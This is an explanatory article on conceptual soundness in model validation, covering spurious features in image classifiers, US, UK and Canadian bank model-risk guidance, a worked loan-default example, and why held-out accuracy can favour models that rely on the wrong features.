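# Conceptual soundness in model validation: does a model rely on features appropriate to its task?

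## What does it mean for a model to rely on the right features?

Conceptual soundness is a criterion in model validation, the review in which an organisation decides whether a model is fit for its purpose. A model here is a procedure that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of an animal, or a loan application into an estimate of risk. Much of validation involves checking whether the outputs are right, while conceptual soundness concerns how the model reaches them. Bank supervisors use the term broadly, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies it to a model's design, assumptions, choice of data and construction. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains large layered networks on examples, use it more narrowly to ask whether a trained model relies on features appropriate to its task.

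*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this narrower sense with a thought experiment that Klas Leino devised. Two image classifiers (models that assign each picture to a category) both output "dog" for a photograph of a dog. For a photograph of a cat, one outputs "cat" but the other outputs "dog" again. The mistaken classifier turns out to detect a tennis ball and associate it with dogs, perhaps because balls and dogs often appeared together in its training pictures, while the other classifier responds to the animal. Mangal and colleagues call the classifier that uses the animal conceptually sound and the one that uses the ball unsound. Testing the unsound classifier only on dogs with balls and cats without them would not have revealed the problem.

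Real models make mistakes of this kind. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a model that takes both pictures and text. The model wrongly reported an absent object in 61% of pictures showing only a background, 65% of those with the object painted out, and 56% of those that kept only an accompanying cue. Further training to break such associations lowered the rates to between 12% and 23%.

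### Two wordings of the definition

One definition of conceptual soundness is how far a model "uses features that are appropriate for its intended task" (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens*). It comes from a demonstration of TruLens, a software tool for explaining models, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2021. Most of the speakers worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and the others, according to Truera's event page (2021), worked at Truera, a start-up with a commercial explainability platform.

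Mangal and colleagues, who include four of the same people, refer instead to a model's tendency to rely on "high-level features" that people recognise as appropriate for explaining its outputs. This wording is more demanding. The features have to make sense at a high level, so ears, muzzles and body shapes qualify but a faint regularity in the pixel values does not. People also have to be able to recognise that the features fit the task, whereas the wording of Datta and colleagues requires only that they do, whether or not anybody has noticed.

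A model can pass on one wording and fail on the other. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by a microscopic property of fur that no person can see, and suppose the property always differs between the species. The property seems appropriate for the task, so the classifier could pass on the wording of Datta and colleagues. It would fail on the other wording, at least until somebody discovered the property and learned to recognise it.

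The wider literature is similarly split on what makes a feature bad. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that 104 appealed to relevance to the task, while 53 appealed to what a human would use. Few of these papers were likely about conceptual soundness by that name, but the counts suggest that the task-based idea is more common. There is still disagreement over who gets to decide which features are appropriate. Both definitions of conceptual soundness are also accompanied by the claim that a sound model must resist tiny, meaningless changes to its input, which does not follow from their wording alone.

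### Features, labels and data

A feature is a property of the input that a model can respond to. In a loan application, it might be the applicant's income. In a photograph, it might be the outline of an ear or the colour of the grass. Bell and Wang describe how developers used to choose features by hand and write code to extract them, so they had to state what they thought mattered. A deep network learns its own features from the raw pixels, which saves a great deal of labour but leaves no list of features for a reviewer to read.

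The network learns from training data, which for a classifier are examples that each carry a label, the answer that the developer wants, such as "dog". Developers keep other labelled examples back as held-out data in order to estimate how the finished model will do on inputs it has not met. Teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh give the rule that the final test set must stay out of every procedure that makes choices about the model, and they reserve a separate "validation set" for comparing variants. (The name is unlucky. Validation in the sense of a whole review of a model covers far more than a score on that set.)

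A core feature is relevant to the label by the nature of the task, while a spurious feature is correlated with the label in the data at hand but is not relevant to it in that way. For pictures of objects, *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core feature as one that is always part of the object's definition, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear alongside the object without being part of it, like the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives fur as an example of a core feature of an otter. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) lists spurious features for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Two of these are eucalyptus, which a classifier may associate with koalas, and forest, which it may associate with mountain bikes.

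The word "spurious" is used in different ways. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang found only 12 papers in their sample that took a causal approach. *Spawrious* (2023) uses the word only for correlated features that a classifier has picked up. It seems more useful to separate whether a feature is spurious from whether a model relies on it. A tennis ball is a poor guide to whether an animal is a dog even if no classifier responds to it, and whether a given model relies on the ball is an empirical question.

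Relying on a spurious feature causes few visible errors as long as the data stay the same. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier that responds to the ground can name both animals correctly in ordinary photographs, but it may mislabel a cow in the desert. A change like this, between the data developers used to train and validate a model and the data it receives in use, is called a distribution shift. The CounterAnimal dataset, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, deliberately creates such a shift with photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their typical habitat and some against unusual backgrounds. Its creators found that CLIP models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text, did decently on the typical pictures and significantly worse on the unusual ones.

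### Accurate, explainable, appropriate

A drop like that is weak evidence that the model was relying on the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested this inference in *Concept Regions Matter*. They hid one group of related image patches at a time from a CLIP model and measured how far the match between picture and text fell. They then compared the patches that mattered with outlines of the animal and the background. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the typical pictures and 46.6% of the unusual ones, but they could trace nearly the same share of errors to the background in both sets (6.23% and 7.26%). Most of the errors were confusions between similar-looking categories. These figures leave out any picture that CLIP labelled correctly because of the background. Agarwal and colleagues show one such picture, of a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, which the model identified from the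 surrounding water.

Accuracy, explainability and appropriate feature use are separate properties, and a model can have any one of them without the other two. A model is accurate if its outputs match the labels, and explainable if a person can correctly describe how it produces those outputs. It uses appropriate features if the features its outputs depend on suit the task.

An ordinary deep network can be accurate without relying on the right features. Singla and Feizi took ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and added noise to selected regions of images chosen from ImageNet. For the class "drake", noise on the regions of any one spurious feature cut accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any core feature cut it by less than 5%. The network had relied heavily on things other than the drake to classify these images correctly. Because this reliance can't be read off the network's weights,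 Singla and Feizi used the internal units of a second network as detectors and paid crowd workers to judge whether each unit responded to the object or to something else. The workers judged 1,160 pairings of a unit with a class and labeled 160 of them spurious. Singla and Feizi also point out that searching for spurious features among a model's mistakes will miss any feature that always yields the right answer.

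A model can be explainable without being conceptually sound. For example, anyone can say exactly how a model reaches every output if it follows the rule "If the picture contains a tennis ball, output 'dog'; otherwise output 'cat'." But the model is wrong about any dog without a ball, and a tennis ball is a bad feature for identifying dogs. An explanation may therefore reveal that a model is unsound. In their slides for the TruLens demonstration, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) say only that accurate explanations can help in assessing conceptual soundness.

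People tend to forget that a model can rely on appropriate features and still be inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues show CLIP labelling a jaguar as a cheetah while responding to the animal and not its surroundings. CLIP is also hardly explainable here, because a map of the regions that mattered shows where the evidence is but not what about the coat or build favoured "cheetah". This makes the example slightly weaker than it looks, since a model can respond to the animal and still use some property of it that has no bearing on the species.

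### A matter of degree

Real models can be partly sound, so Datta and colleagues' phrase "the extent to which" describes them better than the tennis-ball example, in which one classifier is sound and the other is unsound. A network may respond to both the dog and the ball, and it is then useful to ask how much the output depends on each.

One such measure is Singla and Feizi's noise test, which compares how much a model's accuracy drops when core regions are corrupted with how much it drops when spurious regions are. A sound model should show a large drop in the first case and a small one in the second. In 2021, none of the standard image classifiers they tested showed a significant difference between the two. More recent work finds that reliance varies a good deal between classes within a single model. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to make 33,000 pictures of objects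 from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 kinds of background. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, but it barely moved for a few classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. A single verdict of "sound" or "unsound" on the whole model would hide these differences. Some of the fall may come from flaws in the edited pictures, but flaws alone would not obviously explain why the classes differ so much.

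Using context is not always a fault. People also use it to recognise things, as *Spawrious* acknowledges. The paper proposes that reliance on a spurious feature becomes harmful when the feature alone is enough to produce the label with the object absent. The tennis-ball classifier meets that threshold. A classifier that gave a little weight to a ball when the animal was half hidden would not, and might even perform better for it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on them. Extra training on synthetic examples reduced this reliance, including for patterns that were not in that training, but overall performance fell, which is some evidence of a trade-off between the two.

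### Relative to a task

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the model's task, so someone must specify the task before anyone can judge the features. In a picture of a cow in a meadow, the meadow is spurious if the task is to name the animal, but it is the core feature if the task is to name the habitat.

In *Habitat Classification from Ground-Level Imagery Using Deep Neural Networks*, Shi, Norton and colleagues (2025) trained models on that second task, using 5,598 photographs of the British countryside covering 18 habitat types. Surveyors had taken the photographs to help them find their plots again, so some show plot markers, equipment or other surveyors. A model should respond to the broad pattern of vegetation and ignore the people and objects in the foreground. Shi and colleagues compared two kinds of network using heat maps, which mark the regions that contributed most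 to an output. For a Swin Transformer, a design that relates distant parts of a picture to one another, the highlighted regions spread across the scene and mostly excluded the surveyors and their equipment. For an older convolutional design, which works through small local patches, they sometimes centred on those people and objects. The Swin model was also more accurate, at 70% against about 66% for the best convolutional network, although it still labelled 34% of neutral grassland as improved grassland, which the team attributes to how similar the two look.

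A definition like Singla and Feizi's, which ties core features to the object, would mix up the core and irrelevant features in this task. It works for ImageNet because of the labels ImageNet happens to offer. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from its "tench" category in which a person poses with a freshly caught fish. Because "tench" is the only correct label and there is no category for "angler" or "person", everything except the fish counts as irrelevant. If a model is asked what is going on in the same photograph, the person becomes a core feature.

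Training data do not determine which features are right either. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. Its designers intended it to use shape, but another rule fits the training pictures equally well.

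## What do bank supervisors mean by conceptual soundness?

US bank supervisors had made conceptual soundness a formal part of model validation ten years before the TruLens demonstration. They were worried about money, because banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses, and a bad model can lose a bank a great deal before anybody notices. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, calls this danger model risk, meaning the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model.

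Bank supervisors gave two main causes of model risk. A model may contain a basic error, in anything from the choice of theory to the computer code. Or a bank may use a good model for the wrong purpose. An earlier OCC bulletin for examiners, *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), gives the example of scoring applicants for $1 million loans with a model built for small-business loans under $250,000.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve and published it as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance with technical changes in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The three agencies then shared one account of conceptual soundness until they replaced it in April 2026.

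### Three elements of validation

The 2011 text, reproduced in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has three core elements of validation:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness is a review of the model's design and construction, including the evidence behind them.
- Ongoing monitoring checks that the bank has implemented the model properly, and that changes in products, customers or markets have not made it unsuitable.
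- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened in the world, such as which borrowers defaulted.

These elements become available at different times. The OCC noted in 1997 that it normally takes up to 18 to 24 months after a loan is made for the borrower's creditworthiness to become apparent. A bank deciding whether to adopt a new credit model therefore has results on old loans but none on the loans the model will approve, so it relies heavily on a review of the model's design.

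Outcomes can also be hard to interpret once they are known. In an OCC example, accounts with a score of 200 included 60 good ones for every bad one in the data used to build the model, but later only 30. Higher scores still went with lower risk, so the model counted as a valid predictor, even though the bank was making twice as many bad loans at that score as it had expected. A reviewer could not tell from the odds alone whether the economy had worsened or the model had depended on something that no longer held.

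Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis in which a bank compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The interval between observations has to match the forecast period, so a model that predicts default within a year needs a year of outcomes. The agencies accepted that performance on held-out data is important during development, but they wrote that such results "are not substitutes for back-testing".

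The agencies didn't give a reason, but one plausible reason is that a holdout sample often comes from the same years and the same kinds of customer as the training data. If house prices rose throughout those years, neither set of loans contains much evidence about how the model will perform when prices fall. Data from a later period may at least reflect different conditions.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

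The agencies asked reviewers to examine the documents and empirical evidence supporting the methods developers used and the variables they selected. A variable here is an input that somebody has defined, such as income or the number of missed payments. Reviewers were to assess the choice of variables, analyse their effect on the outputs and look for limitations. This part of the 2011 text is closest to the sense of conceptual soundness that concerns a model's features, because it separates whether a variable belongs in the model from how well the model predicts.

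The evidence had to cover the theory behind the model, its main assumptions, its data and its calculations. The agencies also wanted a comparison with alternative theories and approaches. For example, a developer who assumed that default risk rises in a straight line with debt might have to show how the results change if risk rises faster at high levels of debt.

Data had to be reasonably representative of the bank's own portfolio or of market conditions. The agencies thought this especially important when a bank bought data from outside or used a model for a new product. They also asked developers to identify, justify and document any proxy, which is a measurement that stands in for something the bank can't observe directly. A reviewer would hope to learn from the justification whether the proxy is legitimate or just a spurious feature with a sensible name.

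Banks were to carry out sensitivity analysis where it suited the model, which means changing an input or internal setting slightly and checking that the change in output stays within the expected range. A large jump after a small change may indicate an unstable model. Changing several inputs together can uncover unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values helps find where the model stops working.

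Sensitivity analysis is a limited test of whether a variable belongs in a model. A model can respond smoothly and modestly to an irrelevant variable, so a reviewer who looks only for instability will find nothing wrong. The reviewer can catch the problem only by comparing the response with how much the variable should matter, which for an irrelevant variable is close to zero.

Developers also make many choices that data can't settle, and the agencies wanted these judgements to be well informed, documented and consistent with published research and sound industry practice. They called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find faults, have no stake in the model's approval and have enough influence in the bank to get the model changed. If reviewers found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or to use it only under tight constraints.

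Appealing to industry practice probably makes a familiar variable easier to defend than a new one, regardless of their merits. In this part of the review, validators would also find it hard to spot a flawed practice that every bank shares.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Conceptual soundness is still a component of validation, but the passage about it has shrunk from almost 500 words to about 70.

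| Topic | 2011 passage | 2026 passage |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Assess which variables developers chose and how they affect outputs | No mention of variables by name; "data selection" is part of the design |
| Theory | Examine evidence for the overall theoretical construction | Evaluate theory where it is important and practical |
| Alternatives | Compare with other theories and approaches | Benchmarking to other models is one option |
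| Data | Check that data represent the portfolio or market | Assess data selection |
| Sensitivity analysis | Use it where appropriate | No mention |
| Interpretability | No mention | Interpretability measures are one option |

Some of the missing material now appears under model testing, which the agencies treat as part of development. It includes comparing alternative assumptions and methods, and critically assessing data quality, relevance and inputs. A reviewer can still question a variable, since choosing it is presumably one of the "key modeling choices" that remain in the passage, but now has less text to cite.

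The most important addition allows a bank to use interpretability measures or benchmarking when reviewing the theory is less practical. Interpretability measures are tools for working out how a model's inputs affect its outputs. The change seems sensible for many machine-learning models, because there may be little theory to review. For example, a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on the data, isn't built on a theory of why people default. Measuring how its inputs affect its outputs is closer to the feature sense of conceptual soundness than anything in the 2011 passage. But the agencies don't specify which measures are good enough.

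Benchmarking, which compares a model with another model or with outside data, is a weaker replacement. Two models trained on the same loans may well have learned the same spurious feature, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that either was sound. In 2011 the agencies treated benchmarking as part of ongoing monitoring and warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The 2026 passage on conceptual soundness does not include this warning.

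The agencies also removed the sentence about holdout samples from the section on outcomes analysis. They now count testing during development as a form of outcomes analysis, alongside back-testing. They still list "out-of-time" testing, which uses data from a different period, among the tests developers may run. Under the new wording, though, a bank has more room to rely on tests from the development stage.

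SR 26-2 has little direct legal force. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Under a footnote in the guidance, supervisors may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk describes the agencies' position as a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. If that is right, the practical change is larger than it appears from the two documents, which are both non-binding.

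The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have unusually many or complex models, or activities beyond traditional community banking. When the FDIC adopted the earlier text in 2017, it set the threshold at $1 billion, with a similar exception for smaller banks.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to such systems. The guidance still covers other AI models, so a review of conceptual soundness is recommended practice for a neural network that estimates a borrower's chance of default.

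### How validators carry out the review

Guidance this general leaves a validator with a lot to work out. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), written under the 2011 rules, offers a more concrete procedure. Agus Sudjianto worked at the software company H2O.ai and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and Aijun Zhang at the bank Wells Fargo. They describe what they consider good practice and do not survey what banks do, so the paper is better evidence of how experienced practitioners interpret the criterion than of how often banks meet it.

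A validator first checks the data for missing values, impossible entries (such as a negative credit score) and inconsistent formats. Extreme values need a closer look, because an unusually high income may be a typing error or may belong to a rich customer. The validator also checks whether each variable is relevant to the problem. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend doing this by consulting experts who know the business and by measuring how much each variable contributes to the finished model. A variable that contributes a lot but puzzles the experts deserves attention.

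The design of the inputs comes next. Developers often turn raw records into variables with a clearer meaning, such as a person's debt-to-income ratio. Sudjianto and Zhang favour variables with a monotonic relationship to the outcome, meaning that the outcome moves in one direction as the variable rises. For instance, credit scores generally rise with income. A validator can check whether the model follows such a relationship. If two applicants differ only in income and the model gives the one with the higher income a higher chance of default, that result needs an explanation.

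They also propose a statistical test for telling causes from mere correlates. The test asks whether a variable still carries information about default once the validator takes other variables into account. In symbols, a variable X is conditionally independent of default D, given other variables Z, if

P(D | X, Z) = P(D | Z).

In words, once Z is known, X adds no information about the chance of default. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a customer's location, which may correlate with default but not be a causal factor once the bank considers income and credit history. They would prioritize variables that still add information, which they consider more likely to be causes.

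That inference needs care because a variable may keep its link to default either by causing default or by standing in for a real cause that the bank never recorded.

The structure of the model is the last part of the review that bears on features. Sudjianto and Zhang want developers to justify complexity by comparing a complex model with simpler ones, and to prefer the simpler model when it performs about as well. They also recommend models whose structure a person can inspect. One such design writes the prediction as a sum:

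f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here g₀ is an overall average, each gⱼ is the contribution of one variable, and each gⱼₖ is an extra contribution from a pair of variables acting together. A validator can plot the contribution of income as a curve and check whether it slopes in the right direction. The model can't contain hidden interactions among three or more variables, because the formula includes only single variables and pairs.

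Sudjianto and Zhang prefer this to explaining an opaque model after the fact. They warn that the usual tools for such explanations produce approximations that may not describe the model accurately. The 2026 guidance accepts "interpretability measures" without distinguishing the two approaches, which leaves the choice to banks.

### A variable that predicts default for the wrong reason

Suppose a bank is validating a model that estimates whether a borrower will default within a year. In the developers' records of 10,000 past loans, one of the best predictors is the hour the application arrived. Of the 2,000 borrowers who applied between midnight and 5 a.m., 12.8% defaulted, compared with 4% of the other 8,000. The pattern is just as strong in the holdout sample.

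The validator asks what the hour has to do with repaying a loan. The developers suggest that people who apply at night may be in financial distress. This is plausible, but they have no evidence for it, so the validator looks for other differences between the two groups. She finds that 1,600 of the night applications came from a single loan broker, whose office sent them to the bank in overnight batches.

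| Group | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Night, through the broker | 1,600 | 240 | 15% |
| Night, direct to the bank | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Daytime, direct to the bank | 8,000 | 320 | 4% |

Among people who applied directly, those who applied at night were no riskier than those who applied during the day. In this simple conditional independence test, the hour of application adds no information about default once the validator knows which applications came through the broker.

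A model that relied on the hour would work as long as the broker kept its routine. If the broker began to send its batches in the afternoon, a model using only the hour would predict that 4% of those 1,600 borrowers, or 64 people, would default, when the true number would be about 240. A nurse who applied without the broker after a late shift would look about three times as risky as she was.

The validator would probably ask the developers to remove the hour and fit the model again. Replacing it with the broker's name would be an improvement, but the name is also a proxy. If the broker's customers had larger debts, debt is the better variable, and the broker's name may add nothing once the model includes debt. If no recorded variable explains the difference, the bank might reasonably keep the broker's name, document it as a proxy and watch for any change in how the broker finds customers.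 Another competent validator might judge the case differently.

The validator in this example was also lucky that the bank had recorded where its applications came from. Without that record, the hour might have stayed linked to default after every adjustment the validator could make, and the test would then have counted in favour of keeping it. Only the question about repayment would have suggested that something was wrong.

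The OCC once combined the two sides of this dispute in a single test. Its 1997 bulletin dealt with variables that look neutral but put a legally protected group at a disadvantage. The OCC would treat such a variable as justified if it had both a statistical relationship to loan performance and an "understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. The hour of application would meet the first condition, but the validator would say it fails the second. The developers could reply that their story about distress makes the relationship understandable, which suggests that the second condition needs evidence too. This was a fair-lending test, separate from the guidance on conceptual soundness. The OCC rescinded the bulletin in April 2026 along with the 2011 guidance.

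### Rules in the UK and Canada

In the UK, *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. They took effect on 17 May 2024. One covers the development and use of models, and another covers independent validation. The principles apply to any model that informs business decisions, whatever its technology, so the PRA makes no general exception for generative AI. But they cover only firms that the regulator allows to use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold, whereas the American threshold depends mainly on a bank's size.

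Canada's guideline will have the widest coverage of the three. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published *Guideline E-23* in September 2025. From 1 May 2027, it will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, with closer scrutiny for riskier models. Until then, an earlier version applies, which according to Mondaq covers only deposit-taking institutions.

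OSFI retains more of what the US agencies cut. It asks institutions to have someone independent of the developers assess both conceptual soundness and performance, and it includes machine learning in its definition of a model. Data must be relevant and representative of the people or things the model is for, because machine-learning models can "easily mirror unwarranted data relationships" and preserve them in their outputs, which is also a concern in research on spurious features. Reviewers must also judge whether a model is explainable enough for its intended use. OSFI does not specify how a reviewer should find out which relationships a model has picked up.

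### Chosen variables and learned features

In the loan example, the validator could ask about the hour of application because it was on a list. Somebody had chosen and named it, and the validator could ask that person to defend it. The supervisory review works well under these conditions, and much of what Sudjianto and Zhang recommend is meant to preserve them.

An image classifier's list of inputs is of little use for judging whether it relies on appropriate features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches a network as 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. No expert could say whether the 90,000th number is relevant to identifying a dog. A classifier that responds to the dog and one that responds to a tennis ball in the photograph receive the same inputs, so a reviewer who looked only at the inputs would have to approve both or neither.

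The two classifiers differ in the features they have learned from those numbers. Sudjianto and Zhang point out that a common type of network, which replaces negative values with zero between its layers, behaves like a linear formula within each small region of possible inputs. A validator can therefore calculate exactly how much each input counts in a particular case. For a loan applicant, the result might be a weight for income and another for debt, which the validator can check against what they know about lending. A photograph has 150,528 weights, one for each number, and the validator still has to work out whether the pixels that matter form an ear or a ball.

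The same difficulty can arise in a bank, even when people have approved every input. Suppose developers give a network a customer's card payments, with the shop and time of each one. These are legitimate records of how the customer spends money, but the network may learn to infer the customer's neighbourhood from the shops and treat it as a sign of risk. Location is not on the list of variables, so a validator who reads the list will have no reason to ask about it.

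## Why can a model score well on held-out data while using the wrong features?

A validator who can't read a network's features off its list of inputs can't rely on held-out pictures to expose the bad ones. Held-out pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures, so a spurious feature that predicts the label in one set will usually predict it in the other.

### The worse model wins

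Suppose a developer has to choose between the two classifiers in Leino's thought experiment, one relying on the animal's shape and the other on the tennis ball. The developer's photographs come from a website where dog owners show off toys, so 95% show either a dog with a ball or a cat without one. The ball classifier is right on 95% of the validation images. The shape classifier is right on only 92%, because some animals are curled up or half out of the frame.

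The developer picks the ball rule and sells it to an animal shelter, where half the dogs and half the cats have a ball in their pen. The ball rule's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. The shape rule would still have been right 92% of the time.

A larger validation set would have made the developer more likely to choose the worse model, with stronger statistical support for the choice. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n images is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 images, this is roughly 0.4 percentage points for the ball rule, so its lead of 3 points is far too big to be luck. With only 100 images, the margin is about 4 points, and the shape rule would come out ahead by chance about one time in six if the two rules' mistakes are unrelated.

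### Error by group

The fall in accuracy follows from a simple formula. If every image belongs to exactly one group g, then

total error = Σ (share of images in g) × (error rate in g).

Here the ball and label agree in one group of images and conflict in the other. The ball rule makes no errors in the first group and gets every image in the second wrong, while the shape rule has an error rate of 8% in both.

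| Images | Agree | Conflict | Ball rule's total error | Shape rule's total error |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Validation | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 5% | 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 8% |
| Shelter | 50% | 50% | 0.50 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 50% | 0.50 × 0.08 + 0.50 × 0.08 = 8% |

Each classifier and its error rate within each group stayed the same between the website and the shelter, but the share of images in each group changed. The ball rule scores better whenever fewer than 8% of the images conflict, so the developer would have chosen the right model with a validation set in which 10% of the images conflict.

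Real networks tend to mix features rather than rely on one. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which colour agreed with the label in 98% of training examples but only 2% of test examples. An ordinarily trained model scored nearly 99% on the training data and 14% on the test data, while a model restricted to shape scored about 85% on both. A rule that used only colour would have scored 2% on the test data, so the ordinarily trained model presumably still gave shape some weight, though far too little.

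The developer could have caught the ball rule by scoring the 500 conflicting validation images separately, since the rule gets all of them wrong. But somebody would have had to suspect the ball and record which images contained one. There also have to be enough conflicting images to give a reliable score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting models that rely on spurious features, and in all but one of its datasets the groups that broke the pattern had only two examples each. The researchers averaged accuracy over groups, but their validation scores were still well above the final test results, and for the more complex features the scores were sometimes higher for the wrong settings. If a developer tries enough settings, one may get both examples in a group right by chance.

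### What the score guarantees

A held-out score does come with a real guarantee. If the n held-out examples are independent draws from a distribution P, and the developer did not use them to choose the model, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|error on P − held-out error| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is about 1.4 points. This bound is looser than the 0.4-point margin because it holds for any model with any error rate. It holds for both the ball rule and the shape rule, since the formula doesn't include the features a model uses.

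*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes validation on held-out data as a "contract" about average performance on future data from the training distribution, P. The shelter's photographs come from a different distribution, so the contract doesn't cover them. Bank supervisors may have had something similar in mind in 2011, when they refused to let holdout results replace back-testing.

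There are also guarantees that cover a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give their typical form as

|acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc_D is a model's accuracy on the original distribution D, acc_D′ is its accuracy on the new distribution D′, and d is a measure of the distance between the two. One such measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. Between the website and the shelter it is 0.45, because the share of agreeing images falls from 95% to 50% and nothing else changes. The bound therefore allows either classifier to lose up to 45 points. The ball rule loses exactly 45 and the shape rule loses none, so the bound is correct but no help in choosing between them. In practice the developer usually doesn't know the distance either.

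### Why training favours the ball

The two rules in the example were given, but a network has to learn its rule. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. Using any feature that helps predict the label reduces the loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with the task.

On the website's pictures, the ball rule is more accurate than the shape rule. If their mistakes are unrelated, the rules will disagree on about 1,220 of every 10,000 pictures. The ball rule will be right in about 760 of these cases and the shape rule in about 460, so a network will make fewer errors if it follows the ball when the rules disagree. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because no model can get the best possible score on the training distribution without using the spurious feature.

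Many perception tasks are different, because a clear photograph of a dog contains enough information to identify it without the ball. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally defines this case. The core features determine the label perfectly in the training data, and their statistical relationship to it stays the same in testing. The spurious features predict the label imperfectly, and their relationship to it changes. A network could therefore get a perfect score using only the core features.

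Networks often rely on spurious features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on data from the training distribution but differs from the solution the developer intended. In its example, a network learns to tell stars from moons by their location in the image instead of their shape. Which rule a network learns depends partly on details such as the optimisation procedure, which can make some rules easier to learn than others.

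One reason seems to be that training favours simple features, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this on artificial datasets with one simple feature and several complex ones, all equally good predictors of the label. A single straight cut separates the two classes on the simple feature, but a classifier needs several cuts on the complex features because the classes alternate in bands.

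After training several types of network, the researchers scrambled one set of features at a time and measured performance by AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5. Scrambling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0, which means the networks had not used several good predictors. Adding more complex features to the data did not help.

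It is unclear how far this result applies to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. They proposed a definition and showed the bias in networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than modern image classifiers. It is not obvious whether an ear is simpler or more complex than a ball in either paper's sense. Still, a bright green sphere that always looks about the same is probably easier to learn than the shapes of many breeds of dog in many poses.

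The 5% of training examples that conflict with the spurious correlation may not correct the network, because a large network can memorise them. According to *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), networks use a shared rule to classify the examples that match a spurious correlation and fit each exception individually. These individual fits are fragile, so when the same disturbance is applied to every input, the network's answer changes much more often on the exceptions than on the other examples.

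Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions in Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pictured on land and water backgrounds, and then rebalanced the training data. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the developer has group labels. If the memorisation account is right, perfect accuracy on the training data, even on the conflicting examples, doesn't show that a network has learned the animal's shape.

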